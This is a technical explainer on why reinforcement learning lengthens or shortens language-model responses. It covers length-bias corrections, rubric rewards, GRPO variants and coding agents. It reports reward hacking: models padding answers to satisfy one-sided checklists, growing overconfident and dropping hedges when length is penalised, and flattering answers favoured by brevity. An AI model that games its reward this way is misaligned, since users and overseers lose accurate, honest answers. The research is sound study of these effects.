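The correction, called Group Relative Reward Rescaling or GR³, changes the reward before GRPO compares the answers in a group. The reward model first scores each answer, and the procedure converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the score of a reference answer. It then reduces this number according to the answer's length relative to the group:

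r′ = r / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄)

where ℓ is the length of the answer, ℓ̄ is the average length in the group, and α is the strength of the correction, set at 0.33. GRPO then calculates advantages from r′ in the usual way.

Dividing the reward, as GR³ does, has a different effect from subtracting a penalty. Suppose a model writes three answers averaging 1,000 tokens, and compare GR³ with a penalty of 0.5 per 1,000 tokens.

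| Answer | Tokens | Original reward | After subtracting a penalty | After GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good but long | 2,000 | 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.54 |
| Good and shorter | 800 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Poor and very short | 200 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Both methods rank the good 800-token answer first. But subtraction ranks the poor answer above the good long one, so a model could improve its reward by writing very little. GR³ keeps the poor answer last because shortening a low-scoring answer adds little reward. In Li and colleagues' experiments, subtraction rapidly shortened answers and lowered task rewards at every strength tested.

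Using the group average also adapts the correction to the prompt. If a question needs 3,000 tokens and all the answers are about that long, the correction reduces all their rewards by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. A fixed limit of 2,000 tokens would penalize them all.

The value of α still matters. If it is too high, training can suppress the best answers merely for being of average length. The team therefore required that an answer with the group's highest reward and average length should not fall below the group's average adjusted reward:

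r_max / (1 + α) ≥ average of r′

In the example, the left side is 0.9/1.33, or 0.68, and the right side is 0.51, so the condition holds. During a short trial at the start of training, the researchers measured how often different values of α met the condition and chose the largest value that almost always met it. With α at 1, answers became much shorter, but the model improved little.

With GR³, the larger Qwen3 model scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with an average of 1,178 tokens, compared with 90.6 and 2,343 tokens under ordinary GRPO. The smaller model scored 85.9 with 1,377 tokens, compared with 85.8 and 2,374. On AlpacaEval, both models scored higher with GR³ than with ordinary GRPO and used less than half as many tokens. The doubling in length was therefore not necessary for these gains, at least as automated chat benchmarks measure them. Both runs used the same reward model, so developers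 do not need an unbiased reward model to prevent the growth.

### Why checklists reward adding material

Checklists can also reward longer answers, because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. Suppose a checklist has ten items of equal weight, nine for particular content and one for the absence of medical errors. If a new paragraph satisfies two more content items but introduces the answer's first error, it gains 0.2 and loses 0.1. Training would still favour adding the paragraph, because the reward rises by 0.1 overall.

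In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own checklist. Some runs used a weak grading model, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The team sorted 12,956 checklist items from 500 medical prompts by what they rewarded. Items that reward including something, such as a list of three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, made up 90.2% of the weight. Items about correctness or about leaving something out made up 8.6%. During training, the share of "include" items that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share for correctness and "leave out" items fell from 51.6%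 to 49.6%.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. They found a correlation of 0.53 between length and the "include" items satisfied, and essentially zero correlation for the other group of items. They did not train a model on a rebalanced checklist, so the correlations don't prove that the balance of items made the answers longer. That is still the most natural explanation, because the reward had no direct term for length.

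Three leading models then compared answers from before and after training. With the checklist, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
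| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The drop in factual correctness seems to come largely from the answers making more claims. The rating depends on the number of errors, so one or two minor errors earn a 5, three or four earn a 3, and five or more earn a 1. An answer with three times as many claims would therefore get a lower rating even if each claim were as reliable as before. Answers that satisfied more "include" items contained more claims and more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims was no higher. The drop therefore does not show that training made the model worse at judging any single fact, though a patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false statements.

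The judges' instructions also worked against long answers. Judges had to count false claims and rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but with different instructions the judges might have preferred the original model less strongly.

The same trained model also wrote longer answers to questions from HealthBench, whose checklists come from doctors. The average rose from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and the overall rating fell only slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. The smaller growth in length must come from the questions rather than from HealthBench's greater weight on avoiding errors and unwanted content (22.5%), because the model never trained on those checklists.

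Answers grew much less with the stronger grader. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak grader and 2.8 times with the stronger one, while science answers grew to 2.4 and 1.6 times. The weak grader often gave credit when an answer mentioned a topic without making the required claim, or met only half of a two-part requirement. If a loose mention is enough, a model can easily earn reward by covering more topics. Better grading did not eliminate the growth, because a grader that applies a one-sided checklist correctly still rewards added material.

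Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, also observed drift in answer length when they trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial checklists, with a cap of 5,000 tokens per answer. They mainly tested whether inexpensive graders could produce good models, and several did. One of them, Gemma 4 26B, came within about one percentage point of the best grader on average. But when Qwen3 8B graded its own training, the model collapsed and scored below its untrained version. Qwen3 8B had agreed with stronger reference models about as well as Gemma 4 26B had on a fixed set of difficult medical answers, so testing the grader on existing answers did not predict the failure.

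### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Researchers have proposed many ways to make reward models less sensitive to length. ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, separates length from quality within the reward model. Fein and colleagues adjust a reward model after it has been trained. They compare its internal activations for verbose and concise answers, find the direction of the average difference between them, and remove that component before the model computes a score. On the mathematics test, this raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 56.2% to 75.5% when the correct answer was verbose and left it almost unchanged when the correct answer was concise.

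A correction can also look successful on one test and fail on another. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a 2024 method by Huang and colleagues that estimates the effect of length on scores and subtracts it. Across all chat prompts, the method reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. The correlation within each prompt is more relevant, however, because reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction. On mathematics problems the bias was towards longer answers instead, and one reward model's accuracy in picking the best of 64 answers fell by 3.6 percentage points.

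Removing a bias towards length can have side effects on other qualities too. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and the same Skywork reward model as in the Qwen3 experiment, but subtracted a penalty for length:

r′ = r − λ · n/100

where n is the number of tokens and λ is 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting four times. At the highest setting, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as they intended. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became less informative. The chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than an incorrect one dropped from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

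Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for what happens when longer answers no longer earn more reward and training exploits another feature that the reward model overvalues. Confidence is a likely candidate. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" take up tokens, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models were on average about 23 percentage points less likely to score a correct answer above a wrong one if the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Dropping hedges therefore increases the reward both by shortening the answer and by making it more assertive.

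A simplified version of their mathematics shows when this happens. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, each measured on a standard scale, and that the three are normally distributed in the starting model's answers. If a developer removes length from the reward, the average levels of the other two in the fully trained model change by

change in confidence = −ρ(length, confidence) / β

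change in quality = −ρ(length, quality) / β

where ρ is the correlation between two features in the starting model's answers and β is again the penalty for leaving that model. If longer answers tend to contain more hedging, the first correlation is negative and removing length raises confidence. If longer answers tend to be better, quality falls. Both correlations depend on the model in training, so the same correction can help one model and harm another.

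More generally, Lamparth and colleagues prove that a score on a fixed set of answers cannot always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers quality, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The remedy is to train a model with the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select among the model's own answers, and then measure several qualities besides length. None of the 30 published studies in their survey reported enough to confirm that a correction had worked without these side effects.

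Pressure to be brief could also favour answers that flatter users by agreeing with them. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people who described a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them to be at fault, and the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. However, the Llama experiment found no significant change in how often the model gave in to a user.

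The drop in factual accuracy is harder to explain by substitution alone, because higher confidence does not by itself make a model forget facts. The penalty may have done direct harm by rewarding brevity more than a good answer. GR³ avoids this weakness of subtracting a penalty. But Li and colleagues evaluated their chat models on Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval, which test neither stated confidence nor recall of facts, so it is still unclear whether GR³ also avoids the side effects seen in the Llama experiment.

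## Does rewarding correct answers lengthen reasoning?

Sometimes it does. Training that rewards only correct answers has made some models write about eight times as much and others little more than half as much, and accuracy has risen in both cases. Whether responses get longer or shorter depends on how long they are when training starts, whether longer attempts at the same problem succeed more often, and how the training formula weights the tokens of long and short responses.

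### The growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case of growth in response length is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning first, and its responses grew longer throughout training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the response lengths of R1-Zero and that pretrained model on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. The lengths below are in characters and include the reasoning.

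| Responses | Before reinforcement learning | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

DeepSeek's researchers attributed the longer responses to the model learning to check its work, notice mistakes and try other approaches. If such reasoning solves more problems, a reward for correct answers will favour it. The rival explanation is that the training formula penalises long wrong answers less than short ones, so responses would grow even if the extra text were useless.

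Liu and colleagues found that the pretrained model already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait", so reinforcement learning made self-checking more frequent but did not create it. For each question on which R1-Zero sometimes re-examined its work, they sampled 100 responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without re-examination. Re-examination brought no gain on nearly half of these questions. This result is weaker evidence against DeepSeek's explanation than it may seem, because a model probably re-examines its work more often when its reasoning is going badly, and gains on the other questions could be enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

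### The GRPO objective

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, the method that compares several responses to the same question. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J = average over questions of { (1/G) · Σᵢ (1/ℓᵢ) · Σₜ min[ wᵢₜ · Aᵢ , clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ] } − β · KL

- G is the number of responses to one question, and i numbers them.
- ℓᵢ is the length of response i in tokens, and t numbers its tokens.
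- wᵢₜ is the probability the model now gives to a token, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the response. It starts at 1 and moves as training changes the model.
- Aᵢ is the advantage of response i, which every token in the response shares.
- The clip function holds wᵢₜ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Together with the minimum, it stops a token from contributing once the model has moved far enough in the intended direction.
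- KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and β is the strength of the penalty for this. Many developers set β to zero when a program checks the answers.

The advantage compares a response's reward R with the rewards of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Suppose two of ten responses are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct response has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one −0.5. If all ten are correct or all ten are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

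### What dividing by length does

The factor 1/ℓᵢ spreads each response's advantage over its tokens. Two of the wrong responses, with 500 and 1,000 tokens, both have an advantage of −0.5, but the penalty per token is 0.001 for the shorter one and 0.0005 for the longer one. For two correct responses of the same lengths, the reinforcement per token is 0.004 and 0.002. The formula therefore favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues argue that the preference for long wrong responses accounts for part of the growth in length that others had attributed to better reasoning.

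Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), replaces 1/ℓᵢ with a constant, so every token has the same weight. It also doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. With eight responses, it roughly triples the advantages when one is correct but only doubles them when four are.

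The team trained a small pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on MATH questions with both formulas, GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The reward was 1 if the response contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer under both formulas while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward gains slowed, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong responses than the one trained with GRPO, and its accuracy was about the same. Response lengths differed in the same way when the team trained a Llama model that had extra pretraining on mathematics.

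The later growth under GRPO was therefore mostly waste. The early growth needs another explanation, because it also happened when every token had the same weight. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO makes another change at the same time.

R1-Zero's results offer little support for the rival explanation. If lighter penalties for long wrong responses had driven the growth in length, wrong responses should have grown faster than correct ones, but both grew about eightfold. This comparison is rough because R1-Zero solved most of the problems that the pretrained model had failed, so the wrong responses before and after training come from different sets of problems.

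PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO descends, doesn't divide by response length in its published form, but Liu and colleagues found that five popular open-source programs for PPO training did. A team that reproduced R1-Zero's growth in response length with one of these programs therefore could not rule out the bias just because it had not used GRPO.

### When every token has equal weight

*CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a simple condition for when GRPO lengthens responses. Its version of GRPO gives every token in a group the same weight, so it avoids the bias that Liu and colleagues describe, but it still divides advantages by the standard deviation.

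The derivation counts decisions to continue and decisions to stop. A response with ℓ tokens contains ℓ − 1 tokens at which the model went on writing and one at which it ended the response. Reinforcing a token that continues the text makes stopping at that place less likely, while reinforcing the final token makes stopping more likely. A response with advantage A therefore adds A · (ℓ − 1) − A, or A · (ℓ − 2), to the pressure towards length. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the −2A terms cancel, and what remains is a quantity that Han and colleagues call the length mass:

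length mass = Σᵢ Aᵢ · ℓᵢ

Let N be the number of responses and p the share that are correct. The standard deviation of the rewards is then √(p(1 − p)). A correct response has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and a wrong one has −p/√(p(1 − p)). Substituting these values gives

length mass = N · √(p(1 − p)) · (mean length of correct responses − mean length of wrong responses)

Dr. GRPO does not divide the advantages by the standard deviation, so the factor √(p(1 − p)) becomes p(1 − p). The sign is the same in both versions.

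Suppose the model writes eight responses to a question, four correct ones averaging 600 tokens and four wrong ones averaging 900. If we divide by the standard deviation, the advantages are 1 and −1, and the length mass is 2,400 − 3,600 = −1,200. If we don't, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, and the length mass is −600. Both length masses are negative, so training pushes towards shorter responses. If the correct responses average 900 tokens and the wrong ones 600, the length masses are +1,200 and +600, and training pushes towards longer responses.

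A reward for correctness strengthens any existing correlation between length and correctness in the model's own responses. Han and colleagues conclude that a model cannot raise its reward through length alone, because longer responses gain only if they are correct more often. This is true of padding, but the correlation need not be causal. If a model's short responses are mostly careless guesses, training will make responses longer even if the extra text is not what made the longer ones correct.

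The result assumes that rewards are 0 or 1, that all tokens in a response share one advantage, and that the model ends every response itself rather than hitting a length limit. The derivation also leaves out clipping and counts every continuing token equally, even though the model would almost never stop mid-sentence. The sign of the length mass is therefore more reliable than its size.

In Han and colleagues' experiments, responses grew longer under GRPO. If their formula is right, correct responses must have been longer than wrong ones to the same question for much of training. But they plotted only overall length, so their results do not test this prediction.

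### Do the two analyses conflict?

Liu and colleagues and Han and colleagues analyse different weightings, and the same eight responses can produce opposite pressures under them. If GRPO divides by length, the contribution of each response becomes A · (ℓ − 2)/ℓ, which equals A − 2A/ℓ. The A terms again sum to zero, leaving

length pressure = −2 · Σᵢ Aᵢ / ℓᵢ

The result now depends on averages of 1/ℓ, in which short responses count most. For example, four correct responses might have 600 tokens each, while four wrong ones still average 900 but include two of 300 tokens and two of 1,500.

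| Weighting | Calculation | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per token | 4 · 600 − (2 · 300 + 2 · 1,500) = −1,200 | Shorter |
| Divided by response length | −2 · [4/600 − (2/300 + 2/1,500)] = +0.0027 | Longer |

The two results are on different scales, so only their signs are comparable. With equal weights, the 1,500-token wrong responses have the most influence because they contain the most tokens. Dividing by length weakens the penalty on each of those tokens and strengthens it for the 300-token wrong responses, so the model learns mainly to avoid short wrong responses. If all four wrong responses had 900 tokens, both weightings would favor shorter responses. The bias that Liu and colleagues found is therefore real, but it does not always outweigh the other pressures on length.

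### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

R1-Zero's wrong responses were about 1.7 times as long as its correct ones, both before and after training. Applied to these averages, the length-mass formula predicts that training would shorten responses, but they grew. This doesn't contradict the formula, which compares responses to the same question, whereas R1-Zero's averages pool hundreds of questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that hard questions both need longer responses and produce more errors.

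| Question | Correct responses | Mean length | Wrong responses | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 500 | 1 | 400 |
| Hard | 2 | 1,500 | 8 | 1,400 |
| Both together | 11 | 682 | 9 | 1,289 |

When responses to all questions are pooled, wrong responses are nearly twice as long as correct ones. On each question, however, the correct responses are 100 tokens longer, so rewarding correct answers would make responses longer. A finding that long responses are wrong more often therefore does not by itself show that long reasoning causes errors, or that training will shorten it.

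Some causes do operate within a single question. A model that has not found a solution may keep searching, and a weak model can start repeating itself until it reaches the token limit. Each additional step also adds a chance of error. If every step carries a 1% risk of an error that the model never corrects, a chain of 20 steps has an 82% chance of containing no such error, and a chain of 60 steps has a 55% chance. All of these causes make failed responses longer and push training towards brevity. Skipped steps and premature guesses make short responses fail, which pushes training towards longer ones. Which effect is stronger probably differs between models, and the experiments below support that.

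### Where a model starts

In *PocketRL*, Chung and Du (2026) trained the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math on about 8,500 of the harder MATH problems, using Dr. GRPO with a limit of 3,000 tokens per response. Before training, both models averaged roughly 1,100 tokens. After 500 updates, the smaller model averaged 648 tokens and the larger one 593 on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. By the end of training, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 21.9% to 70.0% for the smaller model and from 30.2% to 79.9% for the larger one. The shortening did not depend on the paper's memory-saving training method, since ordinary training with the same reward brought the averages down to 673 and 625 tokens.

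Some of that improvement probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. Chung and Du used the standard Qwen prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a marked final answer. Liu and colleagues found that, before any reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 50.6% of MATH-500 with that prompt and 69.0% when given only the question. A model that can solve a problem but handles the prompt badly writes a lot of unnecessary text that training can remove.

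Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, observed that responses grew longer in one family of models and shorter in another. They trained the same two Qwen models and Gemma-2-2B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, with GRPO on MATH problems. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, Gemma's responses grew from 391 to 3,115 units, while those of the smaller Qwen model shrank from 5,237 to 3,772.

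| Model | Length before | Length after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 345 | 2,938 | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5,008 | 2,749 | 22.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4,370 | 2,671 | 31.9% | 75.4% |

The paper labels these lengths as tokens, but this seems wrong because several of the averages exceed the stated limit of 3,072 tokens. The unit may be characters, since the Qwen figures are about four times the token counts that Chung and Du found for the same models, and English text usually has about four characters per token. The direction and proportions of the changes are still usable.

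Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' starting points. Gemma's earlier training had taught it to answer briefly, and longer attempts succeeded more often, so the reward favoured them. The Qwen models began with redundant and repetitive text, which training removed. On the MATH test set, the three models' final response lengths were within 10% of one another, although one model's responses had started about 15 times as long as another's. The length-mass formula would predict this convergence, because the pressure on length disappears when correct and wrong responses to the same question are equally long, and models may approach that point from shorter or longer responses.

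Responses can also get shorter outside mathematics. The same team used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on questions from physics, business, economics and other subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the model's responses became about a third shorter, and its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 52.7%.

### The token limit

A limit on response length also encourages shorter responses, because a response that reaches the limit usually gets no reward, and training then makes all of its thousands of tokens less likely.

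Suppose a model writes four correct responses of 700 tokens and four wrong ones of 900, and Dr. GRPO assigns an advantage of 0.5 to each correct response and −0.5 to each wrong one. The length mass, which is the sum of each response's advantage times its length, is −400. If one of the wrong responses instead repeats itself until it reaches a limit of 3,000 tokens, the length mass is −1,450. That one response more than triples the pressure towards brevity. Models that ramble before training produce many such responses, which may help explain why the Qwen models' responses became so much shorter.

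The limit also restricts how much growth an experiment can detect. Chung and Du limited responses to 3,000 tokens, so none could have become as long as those of current reasoning models. Experiments with small limits therefore provide evidence that training can remove waste, but weaker evidence that it will not lengthen reasoning on hard problems.

### One model, two directions

The training formula alone can determine whether responses get longer or shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images as well as text, with GRPO and with a related method, GSPO, keeping the data, reward and other settings the same. Responses grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO.

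GSPO replaces the separate probability ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole response:

sᵢ = (probability of response i now / probability when the model wrote it)^(1/ℓᵢ)

This makes training more stable for some large models, but it also affects length in two ways. The exponent 1/ℓᵢ again reduces the weight of each token in a long response. Clipping now applies to the ratio of the whole response, so it removes all of the response's tokens at once.

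Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that the clipping then upsets the balance between correct and wrong responses. Their setting let the ratio rise slightly further above 1 than it could fall below it. Training lowers the probability of wrong responses, so these reached their limit sooner and dropped out more often. Correct responses therefore dominated, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not measure how many responses the clipping removed.

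LUSPO multiplies each response's term in the training objective by the response's length, which restores equal weight per token. The paper that introduced LUSPO compared it with GSPO on two text models.

| Model | Mean length, GSPO | Mean length, LUSPO | Mean accuracy, GSPO | Mean accuracy, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0% | 80.0% |

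The accuracy figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks for the smaller model and two for the larger. Equal weighting made responses 1.5 to 1.6 times as long here, whereas in Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment it limited their growth. In that experiment, dividing by length had reduced the penalty on long incorrect responses, while under GSPO it mainly favoured short correct ones. The extra text also seems to have been more useful here, since accuracy rose with length. The reward included points for correct formatting and a deduction for responses close to the token limit, but these were the same for both methods and cannot explain the difference.

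### Harder questions

The choice of training questions can determine whether a formula shortens or lengthens responses. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the image model with GSPO on questions about diagrams, charts and science, its responses became very short. Its responses grew when they used the same formula and starting model but added 17,000 mathematics problems that require more complex reasoning.

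However, the growth in response length brought little visible benefit. The model averaged 43.6% on six visual reasoning benchmarks both after the run in which its responses collapsed in length and after the run in which they grew. The additional problems were mathematics without images, so they may have improved skills that those benchmarks do not test. Even so, the result suggests that longer responses are not a reliable sign that a model has learned to reason better.

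Questions that need hardly any reasoning should have the opposite effect. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, study questions about speech, sounds and music, some of which a model can answer just by recognizing the audio. For these, they argue, more reasoning uses more computation and increases the risk that the model makes something up. They describe both a collapse of reasoning and unlimited growth as dangers in training. Their own model settled at a stable length, but its reward combined correct answers with a checklist that encourages longer reasoning and a penalty that discourages it. The stable length resulted from that balance, so it provides little evidence about rewarding correct answers alone.

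The standard deviation in GRPO's advantage may also matter, because it gives hard questions, on which few responses succeed, a larger share of the influence on length. In a group of eight with one correct response, the factor in the length-mass formula is 66% of its value for a group with four correct. Without the standard deviation, it would be 44%. If longer attempts help most on hard questions, ordinary GRPO should lengthen responses somewhat more than a version without the standard deviation. None of these experiments tests this effect separately.

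In some settings the formula has little effect on response length. Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen model with Dr. GRPO and GSPO. Its responses shortened by 28% under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, and by 25% under GSPO. The starting model produced so much repetition that removing it apparently affected length more than the choice of formula did.

### Credit for parts of a response

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) attribute growing response length primarily to the equal credit that GRPO gives every token in a response. They argue that GRPO encourages verbose output because it doesn't account, at any point in a response, for how likely the rest is to succeed.

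Equal credit alone does not determine whether digressions become more common. It can let useless text in a correct response survive, but it also leads training to suppress digressions in wrong responses. Chung and Du's models also received equal credit, and their responses shrank by more than 40%. Samineni and colleagues' claim is too strong as a general explanation, although equal credit may well add to growth that has another cause.

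Methods that give unequal credit to different parts of a response do not consistently shorten responses. In Han and colleagues' method, Cliff, a second model finds the first mistake in each wrong response, and training treats the text before the mistake more favourably than the text after it. A parameter λ sets the credit for the text before the mistake, from 0 (no positive credit) to 1 (as much as a correct response). Han and colleagues tested Cliff on Qwen3-4B with four mathematics benchmarks.

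| Training | Mean length in tokens | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1,279 | 61.7% |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 1,506 | 65.7% |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 1,481 | 64.7% |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 1,959 | 64.0% |

Their theory accounts for the increase. With λ at 0, Cliff pushes towards longer responses whenever

mean length of correct responses / mean length of wrong responses > 1 − s

where s is the average share of a wrong response that comes before its first mistake. During training, s settled at about 0.5, so correct responses only had to be more than half as long as wrong ones. In the earlier example with averages of 600 and 900 tokens, the ratio is 0.67. GRPO would shorten those responses and Cliff would lengthen them. With λ at 1, a model can also gain by writing more harmless text before it attempts the difficult step, which is probably why length rose so much while accuracy fell below the level at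 λ = 0.

Wang and colleagues' method, GRPO-VPS, assigns credit differently and has the opposite effect. It divides each response into segments and measures, after each one, how much probability the model gives to the correct final answer. Segments gain credit if they raise this probability and lose credit if they lower it. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this made the smaller Qwen model's responses 11% shorter and raised its average accuracy from 41.0% to 43.6%. Gemma's responses were 23% shorter than under GRPO, and its accuracy was 11.7% instead of 11.1%, but the responses were still about six times as long as before training. Cliff can protect padding because it contains no mistake, but GRPO-VPS gives padding no extra credit because it doesn't make the correct answer more likely.

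## Are coding models and assistants in use becoming wordier?

Some models are becoming wordier, and others less wordy. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gave one of its models far more reinforcement learning and found that it reasoned for longer and took more steps, although its answers to users were concise. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 writes longer replies than earlier Opus models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses about a third as many tokens as its predecessor on coding tasks.

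Evidence from products is harder to interpret than experiments with small models on math problems, because developers change many things between releases and rarely disclose them all. Cognition discloses more than most developers.

### More reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model

*An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an unfinished version of Cognition's coding model SWE-1.6. The team started from the same pretrained model as for its predecessor, SWE-1.5, but had about a hundred times as much computing power for reinforcement learning. The preview scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks. The team tested both models with the same system prompt and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands), so neither the pretrained model nor the harness can explain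 the differences between them.

The preview reasoned for longer and took more turns, especially on harder requests. (A turn is one response from the model, after which the harness runs any tool calls and returns the results.) Some of this extra work presumably helped it solve more tasks. But when Cognition's engineers used the model, they saw it overthink, reason in loops and check its own work excessively. Baronio and colleagues blame large-scale reinforcement learning for these habits.

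That is plausible, but they published no figures for turns or tokens. Besides changing the amount of reinforcement learning, they had also refined the training algorithm, added many more practice tasks and improved the data. The new tasks alone might have lengthened the preview's work, since in Liu, Yin and colleagues' experiment with an image model, adding harder problems was enough to make responses grow instead of shrink.

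The visible text did not become wordier. The team says it fixed faults in SWE-1.5 including unnecessary documentation and unit tests, and describes the preview's answers as "concise and clear". The same training produced a model that worked for longer but gave short answers.

A reward based only on success doesn't penalise extra turns, which could explain the excessive checking. Suppose a model completes an easy task 95% of the time without rerunning the tests and 96% of the time with an extra run. Training will favour the extra run even if it doubles the number of turns. Rewarding only the useful steps is hard because, as *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, the success signal typically appears only at the end of a long series of actions. A pointless check is therefore credited or blamed for the outcome of the whole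 attempt, so the habit should spread only if checking is correlated with success, or by chance.

Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, found that better performance on the hard tasks in its internal benchmark correlated with more thinking and more exploration of the code. If this correlation holds across attempts at the same task, rewarding success will lengthen the work. A correlation across models would be weaker evidence of that effect, since a stronger model might explore more and solve more tasks for separate reasons.

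Fewer steps aren't always better for the user. The SWE-1.6 preview learned to search through code with terminal commands instead of the tools Cognition provided, because the commands could do more at once and finished the task faster. But users had to approve each command, sometimes every 10 to 20 seconds over a long session, and token counts don't measure that burden.

### Adding a length penalty

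Five weeks later, Cognition released the finished model. Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing SWE 1.6* that they repeated the post-training from scratch and added a length penalty to discourage unnecessarily long trajectories. Responses still grew during training, but much more slowly than before. In an ablation, a test meant to isolate the effect of one change, the number of turns stayed flat and the share of tasks solved remained similar. The finished model performed about as well as the preview on SWE-Bench Pro.

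Much of the preview's extra work was therefore probably unnecessary, at least for passing that benchmark. Similarly, in chat, Li and colleagues removed nearly all the growth in answer length without lowering benchmark scores. But the release differed from the preview in other ways too. Choudhury and colleagues call the penalty "one contributing factor", and they also trained the model to rely less on the terminal.

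The number of turns can also stay flat while the model does more in each one. A turn in which it opens three files counts the same as a turn in which it opens one, and the finished model more often made several tool calls at once. Making calls together saves tokens even if the model opens just as many files, because it rereads the history less often. In the earlier example of a session with 20 tool calls, making two calls per turn would cut the total input from 390,000 tokens to 190,000.

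### SWE-1.7 and SWE-2

Cognition's next model, SWE-1.7, started from Kimi K2.7, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) used a length penalty that alternated during training to encourage concise output without loss of correctness. They reported that the model had acquired "careful exploration and concise reasoning", but users complained that it explored too much and overthought simple tasks.

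Both descriptions can be true, because an agent can write very little at each step and still take many steps. A penalty that applies mainly to the text the model writes does little to discourage it from opening another file, since the command is only a few tokens long.

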